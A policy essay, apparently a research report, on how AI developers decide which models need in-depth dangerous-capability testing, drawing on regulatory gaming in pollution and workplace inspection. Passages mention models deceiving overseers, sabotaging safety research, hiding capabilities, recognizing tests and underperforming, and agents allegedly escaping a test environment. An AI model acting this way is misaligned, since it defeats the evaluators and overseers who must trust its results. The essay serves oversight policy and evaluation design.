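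The template's benchmarks for weapons of mass destruction test only biology, and it has none for persuasion, although companies may add domains. A later template from METR (2025), based on the EU Code, includes harmful manipulation. By late 2026, limits based on the leading models of early 2024 would require fuller testing of most new general-purpose models, so a developer would have to justify higher limits or do the extra testing.

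### The case for covering every domain

Developers can be wrong about which domains are remote, and they won't discover the mistake in a domain they never test. Suppose a company sets aside six domains and is 95% sure about each. If its errors are independent, there is a 26% chance that it is wrong about at least one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google differ over manipulation, which suggests that 95% would be too confident for that domain. Cyberattack also once looked remote, but less than a year later it no longer did.

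Regular testing also reveals trends. Suppose a developer tests a model for manipulation for the first time after an alarming incident, and the model scores 40% on a test where 70% would be worrying. The developer has about 15 releases to prepare if scores have been rising by 2 points per release, but only two if they have been rising by 15. It can't tell which from a single score. It could recover the trend by running the test on older models, provided that it still has them and can use them with up-to-date tools.

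A common minimum would also make companies easier to compare. At present, one company has an exploratory threshold for manipulation and others have none, so it is hard to tell whose models are most manipulative. But requiring everyone to cover the same domains would only partly solve this. Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the AI Office enforces its rules using definitions that companies largely write themselves and that are hard to compare. She proposes a public classification of the choices behind safety claims, such as what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. Shared benchmarks would help more directly, if companies ran them with similar prompts and tools.

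### The case for concentrating

The main argument against testing every domain is that specialists are scarce. A virologist who spends a month documenting a model's weakness in an area nobody is worried about cannot spend that month testing a model close to the biology threshold. Automated tests take far less specialist time once somebody has built them, and the Code encourages companies to share test methods, which would spread the work of building them.

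Compulsory tests can also become a formality. A company that must report on manipulation but has no good way to measure it may run a poor test, get a low score and present the score as evidence of safety. Readers would be worse off than if the company had admitted it did not know. OpenAI's reluctance to rely on tests of manipulation before release is reasonable in this respect. In tests of nuclear risk, staff without security clearance may also be unable to judge whether a model's answer is correct.

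This objection is strong against requiring the same in-depth work in every domain, but weaker against requiring a light minimum, as long as companies can report that they have no valid test and regulators treat that as uncertainty instead of a pass. The Code's safety margin lends some support to this approach, since companies must allow for the possibility that their tests failed to bring out a model's full ability.

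### Reserving a share for remote domains

A developer could combine the two approaches. It would run automated tests in every domain for each major release. It would assign most of its specialists' time to domains near a threshold and reserve a fixed share for the others.

Suppose a company has 100 weeks of specialist time a year, two domains near a threshold and four remote ones. Each near domain has a 10% chance of containing a model over the threshold. If specialists spend w weeks on a domain that contains one, let their chance of finding it be

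1 − e^(−w/25)

The first weeks are the most productive under this formula. Fifty weeks give an 86% chance of success, 40 weeks give 80%, and 5 weeks give 18%. The company can split all its time between the two near domains, 50 weeks each, or give them 40 weeks each and spend 5 on each remote domain.

| Chance that each remote domain is over its threshold | Expected misses with no reserve | Expected misses with a 20% reserve |
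|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.067 | 0.073 |
| 2% | 0.107 | 0.106 |
| 5% | 0.227 | 0.204 |

With these figures, the reserve reduces misses if each remote domain has more than about a 1.8% chance of being over its threshold. The difference is small in every row, so a reserve of this size would protect against a mistaken list of domains while adding few misses if the list is right. The calculation treats all misses as equally harmful. If a miss in a remote domain would do more damage, as OpenAI expects for nuclear weapons, the reserve would be worthwhile at a lower probability.

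The company does not know those probabilities, and the reserved weeks would help it estimate them for the following year. It should fix the share in advance, because in any month the domain closest to a threshold will seem more urgent. It should also spend each domain's five weeks on one strong model, because spreading them across six releases would leave about four working days per model, too little to learn much.

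The company would use the time differently in each domain. Persuasion is fairly easy to study, since researchers can recruit thousands of volunteers online and have them discuss harmless topics with a model. Five weeks might be enough to run one such experiment and compare a new model with an old one. For nuclear weapons, the company would need government experts with clearance, and it might spend most of the time set aside for this domain preparing the model and unclassified substitute tasks for them. Radiological weapons are easier to test, at least with written plans, so a company with only a few weeks could start there.

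## Who decides that a model is not near a threshold

A minimum level of testing in every domain helps only with models that a company considers covered by its rules. If the company decides that a model falls outside them, or lacks the one ability that would trigger more work, much of the testing and reporting never starts. Critics have challenged several such decisions since 2025. In each case, the developer had written the rule, applied it to its own model and decided how much to explain.

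### GPT-4.1 and the meaning of "frontier"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025. The model was better at coding than its predecessor, GPT-4o, and could take in about a million tokens at once. OpenAI published no system card, and a spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that none would follow because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

In its 2023 framework, still in force that day, OpenAI had committed to evaluating its frontier models and retesting whenever effective compute more than doubled. A day later it published the revised framework, which covers every frontier model meant for outside users. OpenAI gives o1 and o3 as examples of frontier models but does not define the term. It also promises to publish test results only for "major deployments", which it doesn't define either.

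Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that system cards were the industry's main way to tell the public what safety testing a company had done. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, thought the model's improved performance made a report more important.

OpenAI gave fuller reasons a month later, when it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, wrote that the model offered no new ways of interacting with it and was not more intelligent than o3. The same month, OpenAI opened a web page with safety results for its models. OpenAI never published a system card for GPT-4.1, and the web page covered matters such as refusals and factual errors but not dangerous capabilities.

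The comparison with o3 was a reasonable argument. OpenAI had tested o3 for dangerous capabilities and found it below the High threshold in every domain, so a weaker model was probably below it too. Anthropic later made a similar argument for Claude Sonnet 5. But OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-4.1, and the researcher Owain Evans reported within days of the release that fine-tuning it on insecure code produced misaligned answers more often than it did with GPT-4o. A comparison of general intelligence does not cover that difference. If OpenAI had published its reasons in April, critics could have raised the point before customers started using the model.

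### GPT-5.3-Codex and a disputed table

OpenAI tested GPT-5.3-Codex for dangerous capabilities before releasing it in February 2026, and treated it as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. The dispute was about what that label required.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that a model rated High for cyber capability needed safeguards against the model going rogue, for example by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its capabilities. The group complained that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release (Fortune, 2026). If so, OpenAI broke its own framework and therefore also SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

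OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the extra safeguards are needed only if a model has both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. OpenAI had tried to clarify this in the model's system card.

Both readings have some basis in the text. In OpenAI's table of thresholds, the column of requirements for a High cyber model includes safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", with no condition attached. The neighboring column, which describes the danger, mentions models that could get around OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The Midas Project's reading is more natural because it relies on the requirements column, where a reader would expect to find any conditions on the requirements.

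OpenAI could have complied even on that reading. Its framework accepts several arguments that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm, including that the model cannot act autonomously, if tests of long-range autonomy support this. On either reading, OpenAI's decision that it owed no further safeguards depended on its judgment that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, an ability it did not yet measure with its standard procedure. OpenAI had put long-range autonomy on its research list because it considered its account of the danger too immature for full tracking, and it had set no High or Critical threshold for it.

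California's Attorney General does not appear to have ruled publicly on the complaint. In November 2026 the state sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The caption of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The suit alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight, and ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped their test environment. The disputed safeguards were meant for dangers of this kind, but the suit concerns later, experimental models, so it doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex.

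After the release of GPT-6 Astra, the Midas Project also alleged that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including one for loss of control, and had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

### An "experimental" release at Google

Google had a similar dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it released to the public in March 2025 without a model card, its equivalent of a system card. Google told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. It had already done safety testing internally. A short card appeared about three weeks later, and critics complained that it had little detail.

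In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the safety commitments it made at an international summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was honoring those commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had examined the model at issue. No regulator could settle the question because the commitments were voluntary.

Google would find it harder to repeat the testing part of the argument under its current framework. The framework's exemption for low-risk releases covers small, private releases to particular groups, so a model open to the public would need a full assessment whatever Google called it. Google still does not commit to publishing the results on the day of release.

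### Where the frameworks put the decision

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes the "final determination" when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, can reappoint them, and chooses the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. The leaders who decide whether to reappoint a member may therefore want a release that the member opposes.

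The group rules only on cases that someone brings to it. OpenAI keeps an internal record of the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary of the test results and recommendations. But if staff think a model is obviously not covered, they have no reason to refer it, so the group has no decision to record. Any employee can report a suspected breach of the framework, but only if they know about the model and the decision.

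Google does not name a decision-maker. It writes "we determine" and "we believe" when explaining which new versions need a full reassessment. Its governance section is a single paragraph about legal, compliance and safety reviews with "escalation procedures". The GovAI team member who reviewed *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that it is unclear who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

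Google also defines a frontier model by comparison with its other models, as one whose general abilities are close to theirs or exceed them. Suppose Google's best model scores 100 on some index of ability this year and 150 next year. A new model that scores 100 would be at the frontier this year but might not be next year. Google says it "may" check models below the frontier, so a small model with an unusual strength in biology would get a full assessment only if Google chose to check it.

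### What California and New York require

SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including operations used for later fine-tuning. Developers with annual revenue of $500 million or more must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks (Fortune, 2026). When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

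The law therefore makes one classification independent of the developer's judgment. A company can't avoid the reporting duties by declaring that a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations is not "frontier." But companies rarely publish the number of operations, so outsiders usually can't check it. A model distilled from a larger one might also fall below 10²⁶.

The company still makes most other classifications. A California Assembly committee amended the bill to require developers to include capability thresholds in their frameworks, but the law does not set those thresholds or prescribe tests for them. A developer must publish a new report for a "substantially modified" version of a model, but it decides which changes are substantial and must explain in its framework how it does so.

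SB 53 constrains these decisions indirectly. A company that promises to test every model above a certain level can face a penalty for skipping one, and the law forbids materially misleading statements about compliance. These rules made the wording of one table in OpenAI's framework a possible legal issue. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, since a vague commitment is harder to break. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to have these duties. Delaying a release could easily cost more.

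Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate document to comply with SB 53 and the EU's rules. The GovAI reviewer thought the separate documents were unnecessary and welcomed Google's apparent decision to keep a single framework. With two documents, a company might argue that only the promises in the compliance document are enforceable.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required them to keep records of their tests detailed enough for others to repeat them. Hochul and the legislature then agreed on amendments that brought the law much closer to SB 53. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72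 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Both laws mostly make developers disclose and follow their own rules for classifying models. Even the June version of the RAISE Act would not have required developers to record why they omitted a test.

Some companies now want more regulation. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it called for the law to go further. One expert told Fortune that this might partly be an attempt to hinder competitors.

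### Why developers should have some discretion

Developers know far more about their models than anyone else does, including what data they used, how unfinished versions behaved and which tests did not work properly. When Anthropic ranked Claude Opus 5 below Claude Mythos 5 in biology, it relied on observing how the models spent their time on long projects. A regulator with only the benchmark scores would probably have reached a different conclusion.

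Fixed rules can also go out of date, as METR's suggested benchmark limits have, or encourage hasty work, as Anthropic's three-month testing interval did. Requiring a full assessment for every release would take up specialists' time with minor updates. Companies might respond by releasing fewer updates, including ones that fix safety problems.

Discretion can also make a company more cautious, as OpenAI was with GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra. If a rule had tied safeguards to a fixed test score, OpenAI might have waited to apply them.

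### Why discretion is risky

Even a developer acting in good faith is likely to err toward less testing in borderline cases, because much of the harm from a misjudged model would fall on other people. Staff who doubt that a model is safe also have to justify a delay with a known cost, while those who think it is unremarkable can usually proceed without proving it.

A decision not to test also leaves little evidence. Outsiders can criticize the method of a poor test, but they may never learn that a company had to decide whether to test at all. People noticed that GPT-4.1 had no system card because the model was famous and earlier ones had cards. They would not notice a similar omission for a model that only employees use.

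Despite these objections, the developer's greater knowledge of its model is reason enough to let it make the initial judgment. But that knowledge does not justify keeping the judgment secret or denying everyone else the power to reopen it. It should also make it easier for the developer than for anyone else to explain why the model needs no further testing.

### Written reasons and outside orders

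The easiest remedy is to write a short explanation for every decision not to run an in-depth assessment. It would name the person who made the decision, the earlier model used for comparison, the results that support the comparison, any differences in tools or fine-tuning, and the date the judgment expires. This need not take much work, since Heidecke's explanation of GPT-4.1 was only a few sentences long. Companies could give a regulator the full version and publish a summary that omits details useful to attackers.

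Such explanations could turn into boilerplate, and they include only the reasons a company is willing to write down. They would be more useful if someone outside the company could act on them by ordering an in-depth assessment.

Suppose developers decide 30 times in a year that a model needs no further testing, and 3 of those decisions are wrong. An outside body can order five assessments, each certain to reveal a mistake. If it has no information and chooses at random, the chance that it finds at least one of the three is

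1 − (25 × 24 × 23) / (30 × 29 × 28) ≈ 43%

If written reasons let the outside body narrow the choice to the ten weakest cases, and all three mistakes are among them, the chance that its five orders catch at least one rises to 92%. If only two are among them, the chance is 78%. Real assessments are less reliable than this, but the same five orders are much more likely to catch a mistake when the outside body can read the reasons.

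The power to order tests has drawbacks too. A regulator with few experts might order the wrong tests or delay a useful product, and the tests would take specialists away from other work. A yearly cap on orders and a deadline for each would limit these problems. The tests could also take place after release, unless the company planned to publish the weights.

The EU's AI Office can already evaluate models itself, but neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives a state agency a general power to order a capability test before release.

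### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators lasting access to the company, much like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge. One argument for such access is that testing only the finished model is too late to catch problems that arise earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

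Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started work. Anthropic argues that evaluators should examine the evidence relevant to its safety decisions and publish their conclusions, because it cannot publish all of that evidence itself without helping attackers or competitors. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto what the six METR employees publish. It can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

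METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could disclose this and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

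OpenAI followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organizations, each with its own task. METR appears twice in the table because it works with both companies.

| Evaluator | Company | Task | Staff and length |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Broad risk assessments | Six people, ongoing |
| METR | OpenAI | Misaligned behavior in the largest reinforcement learning run, and monitoring | – |
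| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert oversight | Six people, four months |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of tests for behavior such as deception | Six weeks |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analyzing the inner workings of models during training | – |

The evaluators embedded at OpenAI are not tasked with checking whether the company has classified a model's dangerous capabilities correctly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's statement that the first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. This work could still be relevant to a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, which partly concerned safeguards against misalignment, but it would not have helped with GPT-4.1.

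The terms are also narrower than Altman's pledge suggested. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. OpenAI can also ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which outsiders otherwise know least about. In return, Transluce will publicly report which requests OpenAI refused. It takes no payment from OpenAI, and it will give its unredacted findings to the board's safety committee.

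Evaluators' conversations with employees are also restricted. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must inform OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, and that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. These limits make undocumented decisions harder to find, since a conversation may be the only trace of a choice not to test. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators.

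Evaluators also need time and independence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is sensible for a security flaw, but it could mean that a wrong classification is not made public until after a release. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects Amodei's comparison of METR to the supervisors who work inside banks, and says that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them.

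The most serious objection is that the evaluator lacks authority. A bank supervisor is backed by a regulator, but Transluce has no right to order an in-depth assessment or stop a release. If OpenAI refuses a request, Transluce can appeal only to OpenAI's executives and board. Still, an evaluator that can publish a refusal makes it harder for the company to refuse.

Amodei's pledge gave embedded evaluators the job of verifying that a company keeps its safety commitments, so METR could reasonably ask Anthropic to show it every decision that a model was not "significantly more capable" than earlier ones. METR could then publish the number of such decisions and how many it disagreed with, even if Anthropic redacted the technical reasons.

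## Risk-based inspection of factories and the gaming it invites

Regulators of factories and workplaces have too few inspectors to visit every site, so they concentrate on the sites they think are most dangerous. Economists have measured how well this works by studying programs that chose some inspections at random. They have also measured how polluters and local governments behave when they can predict an inspection.

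### Extra inspections in Gujarat

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board oversees about 20,000 industrial plants in western India. In an experiment that began in 2009, it doubled the inspection rate at some plants and assigned the extra visits at random. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) found that the extra inspections only slightly increased compliance with pollution limits.

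The experiment covered 960 plants, half of which were due for extra inspections, according to Duflo and colleagues' *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (2018). The officials who decided on penalties did not know which group a report came from, so they could not favor either group. In one comparison at the end of the experiment, about 60% of readings were within the limits at plants without extra inspections. The extra inspections raised that share by 2.5 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

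Duflo and colleagues suspect the random inspections were poorly targeted, because they found fewer extreme violators than the inspections the board chose itself. The board was most likely to act on extreme violations. On average, it took no further action at 83% of the points where it could have acted, and a reading more than five times the limit lowered the chance of inaction by 12 to 18 percentage points. An extra visit to a plant slightly over the limit was therefore unlikely to lead to action.

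When the board itself chose which plants to inspect, it relied on what it knew about each plant's pollution. Half the plants got fewer than one inspection a year, while those the board expected to be dirtiest could get ten. In Duflo and colleagues' simulations, inspections chosen by the board cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

Inspectors can achieve a gain of that size with only a rough guess about which plants are dirtiest. Suppose 10 plants in 100 are extreme polluters, and an inspection removes 10 units of pollution at each of them but only 1 unit at any other plant. A random inspection removes 1.9 units on average. To remove three times as much, inspectors need to pick an extreme polluter about half the time. Duflo and colleagues found that the board's information was poor, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

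The threefold figure comes from a model fitted to the experiment, because the board kept its discretion throughout. The model also assumes the board picks plants in order to cut pollution as much as possible. Officials who protected friends or took bribes would cut it less.

### Auditors paid by the polluters

Gujarat also requires plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, whom the plant normally chooses and pays. Under the rules, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification. But plants could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, often less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors probably never took them.

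In a two-year experiment with 473 plants, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, changed the arrangement for half of them in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
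- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat readings.

Under the old arrangement, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading was within the limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The new arrangement made such false reports 80% less likely. Some auditors worked under both arrangements at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people.

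Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants cut it most. Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They found some evidence outside the randomized comparison that paying for accuracy helped by itself.

### Choosing which workplaces to visit

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners each year inspect less than 1% of the workplaces they oversee. From 1999 to 2014, OSHA ran a program that listed the workplaces with the highest reported injury rates. If a local office could not inspect every workplace on its list, it entered the number it could inspect into software, which picked that many at random.

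Because of the random choice, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, could compare similar workplaces with and without an inspection. Each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries (9%) over five years. Using machine learning, they estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing the workplaces where an inspection would prevent the most. Their article in The Regulatory Review, *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), puts the gain at up to 16,000 injuries prevented and nearly $1 billion over a decade, with no increase in the inspection budget.

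OSHA could have done nearly as well with a simpler rule that chose the workplaces with the most predicted injuries at the time of the visit, without estimating how each would respond to an inspection. Its actual lists relied on old records, such as the 2006 injury counts used for the 2008 list. An AI developer that used last year's test results to assign its red-teamers would have the same problem.

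These gains are estimates, because OSHA has not tried the new lists. They also depend on injury reports that employers write themselves, and an employer who knew that a high number would lead to an inspection might report fewer injuries. To guard against this, OSHA audited a random sample of the reports, with large fines for inaccurate ones, as Johnson and colleagues explain in the paper's appendix. Each year it also added to its inspection list some workplaces that had reported very few injuries or had not replied. An AI regulator could likewise treat a surprisingly low score on a dangerous-capability test as a reason to look more closely.

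### Cleaner air on monitored days

The Environmental Protection Agency lets many American air-quality monitors run only one day in six, because daily measurement costs about twice as much. It used to publish the schedule a year ahead. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used 13 years of satellite images to see what the air was like on the other five days.

The satellite detected 1.6% less particulate pollution on monitored days, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap grew to more than 7% when a county's recent pollution was close to the legal limit, and was almost zero when the same county's air had recently been clean. Zou found no gap at sites with daily monitoring, and the gap disappeared after a monitor was retired. Weather and traffic do not follow the six-day monitoring cycle, so some people were probably cutting pollution on monitored days.

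Local governments, as well as factories, may have acted to keep readings low, since counties over the limit face costly restrictions. Zou found that, across 346 cities and metropolitan areas, officials were 10% more likely on monitoring days to issue a public warning asking people to pollute less.

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) later found a similar pattern. The table shows its results next to Zou's.

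| Type of site | Difference in particulate pollution | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One day in six | 1.6% lower on monitored days | Zou |
| One day in six, county near the limit | Over 7% lower on monitored days | Zou |
| One day in three | 9% higher when offline | EPA Office of Inspector General |
| Daily | 4% higher when offline | EPA Office of Inspector General |

The last row seems to contradict Zou, who found no gap at daily sites. But a daily monitor has no scheduled days off, so it is offline only when something interrupts it. The inspector general warned that local agencies could switch monitors off when they expected bad air, but stressed that its averages did not prove malicious behavior at any particular site. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) developed a method for detecting such shutdowns.

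The gaps are small but may have serious consequences. About 36% of the intermittent sites had worse air on average when they were offline. Of those, 18% would have gone from meeting the standard to failing it if the calculation had included the gap.

### How Volkswagen's cars passed the test

Volkswagen exploited a fully predictable emissions test. In the standard American test, a car runs on rollers, following a fixed pattern of speeds for about 31 minutes. The pattern is public so that anyone can repeat the test fairly. *How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, explains that Volkswagen's engine software compared the time and distance driven with the known pattern and turned down some of the pollution controls if they did not match.

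Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these diesel vehicles in the United States, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The vehicles met emissions standards in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road. Contag and colleagues later examined 926 versions of the engine software and found a potential cheating device in 406 of them. They also identified a timer-based device in a Fiat model.

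Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the problem, which the EPA's official tests had missed, by measuring emissions on the road (Krisher and Daly, 2015). The EPA's priorities had contributed to the failure. An EPA official said that diesels had not been the top priority because they made up only 1% of American vehicles (Fortune, 2015). He also said the agency had let European regulators take the lead because half the cars in Europe were diesels (Associated Press, *EPA to change diesel tests to thwart VW-like cheating*, 2015). Both decisions were sensible ways to save effort, but together they left American diesels with little scrutiny beyond a test that Volkswagen knew how to beat.

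### What carries over to AI developers

The threefold gain in Gujarat is of limited use as a guide for AI developers, because a regulator inspects other organizations and a developer usually screens its own models. The board's choices worked because it knew something about the plants and, at least in the study's model, wanted to find the worst ones. A developer knows much more about its models, but finding a dangerous one may force it to delay a release. In some respects, a developer that picks its own tests and evaluators is closer to a plant that picks its own auditor. The result therefore gives more support to letting an outside body choose which models to examine than to letting the developer choose.

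Developers have reasons to look for danger, including their reputation and their own safety, and OpenAI took precautions with GPT-6 Astra before it was sure they were necessary. It would therefore be wrong to assume that developers cheat as often as Gujarat's auditors did, but each kind of gaming by polluters has a possible counterpart in AI.

**Training towards the screening benchmark.** A developer that wanted to avoid an in-depth assessment would need a low score on the screening benchmark, so it could train its model to fail the kinds of question in the screen while leaving the same knowledge available to anyone who asked differently. There is no public evidence that a developer has done this. Accidental contamination is documented, as with Astra and the public software flaws in ExploitBench, but it raises scores and so makes further testing more likely.

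An outside tester could check whether a developer had deliberately trained a model to do badly on the developer's own questions by writing new questions on the same topics. If the model did much worse on the developer's questions than on equally difficult new ones, the developer would need to explain the gap. Models that recognize tests by themselves are a separate problem, because they could underperform without anyone training them to.

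If in-depth trials took place twice a year, a developer could release its riskiest model just after one. This is only a possibility so far, and it would be hard to prove because companies have many ordinary reasons to release a model on a particular day. Zou could detect strategic timing because nothing else in a city runs on a six-day cycle. Researchers could study developers in the same way only if the test dates were arbitrary.

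A developer could avoid testing by splitting one large improvement into updates too small to trigger it. Frequent small updates are well documented, and OpenAI gave them as a reason for automating its tests, but nobody has shown that a developer split up an improvement to avoid testing. The effect on safety is the same whatever the motive, and a rule like Anthropic's old one, which compared each new model with the last fully assessed one, would catch the accumulated gain.

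Developers that decide a model is not covered by their rules also resemble local agencies that leave a monitor off when pollution is high. Several such decisions are documented, including OpenAI's treatment of GPT-4.1, but there is no documented evidence that developers made them to avoid scrutiny.

A regulator could also check for scores clustered just below the alert level, like the readings just below the limit in Gujarat. Suppose 10% of honest scores would fall in a narrow band just below that level. A developer with 24 scores in a year would expect two or three in the band, and would get six or more by chance about 3% of the time. A cluster would give the regulator a reason to order an in-depth assessment, but it would not prove cheating, since one developer's models tend to get similar scores. The regulator would need to see all the scores and the thresholds, which developers do not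 always publish.

### Random selection

Random audits of cleared models, discussed earlier as a statistical check on the screen, can also deter developers from cutting corners, and a small number can be enough to do this. Suppose a developer clears 20 combinations of model and risk domain in a year, and an outside body picks 4 at random for in-depth assessment. If the developer had cut corners on 5 of the 20, the audits would have a 72% chance of including at least one of them.

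The developer also has to lose something if an audit catches it. If skipping proper tests saves $10 million and the chance of being caught is 20%, the penalty must exceed $50 million to deter the developer. That is fifty times the maximum for one violation of California's SB 53. Bad publicity or an order to withdraw the model could cost far more, but a developer might reasonably doubt that either would happen.

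The two Gujarat experiments fit this reasoning. Random inspections of plants did little when the board mostly left moderate violators alone. Random checks on auditors were part of a package that worked well, and in the package's second year the auditors' pay depended on the results. Large penalties are not enough either if companies expect to escape detection. Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil claims, but it had sold the cars for years before anyone caught it.

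Purely random selection would waste specialists' time on models that are almost certainly harmless. OSHA's method is a good compromise, because it ranked workplaces by risk and then chose at random from the top of the list. An AI developer could state how many in-depth assessments its staff could support, and let an outside body draw models at random from a high-risk list, with a few places reserved for models with low risk scores. The developer should not make the draw itself, because it could repeat the draw until it liked the result.

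### Undisclosed tests

After the Volkswagen scandal, EPA (2015) told carmakers that it might test any vehicle under conditions that drivers could reasonably encounter, in addition to the standard test. "We aren't going to tell them what these tests are," an official told reporters, according to Good Morning America. The agency could still use the public test to compare cars fairly, and the undisclosed tests made cheating on it harder.

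AI evaluators could do the same by publishing the topics and scoring rules but withholding the questions. This would make it difficult to train a model to fail a particular screen. But outside researchers cannot check a hidden test for mistakes, and a developer cannot easily challenge an unfair result. Evaluators could reduce both problems by publishing each set of questions once they had replaced it. They would have to replace the questions often anyway, because a developer that runs the model on its own computers can usually see what the evaluator asks.

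A monitoring schedule also has to be kept secret from the right people. In response to its inspector general, the EPA restricted the air-monitoring schedule to state, local and tribal agencies and their laboratories. Factories may now find it harder to plan around the schedule, but local governments still have it, and Zou's results suggest that some of them contributed to the gaming. The agency also promised regular comparison with independent pollution measurements, which does not depend on secrecy. Similarly, hiding an AI test from the public achieves little if the developer's own staff write it, run it and choose the date.

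### Independent payment

The 2013 experiment is the best evidence for paying evaluators from a common fund, although this was only one of four changes the experiment made. AI companies could contribute to such a fund in proportion to their revenue, and a regulator or independent board could assign evaluators and pay them from it. The flat fee in Gujarat was high enough to pay for real measurements. AI evaluators need enough time as well as money, and Irregular was short of time when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

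Random assignment would be harder in AI than in Gujarat, where many firms could do the work. Very few organizations can assess a model's ability to help with biological weapons, and some have close ties to the developers. If only two are qualified for a task, choosing between them at random does little to make either one independent.

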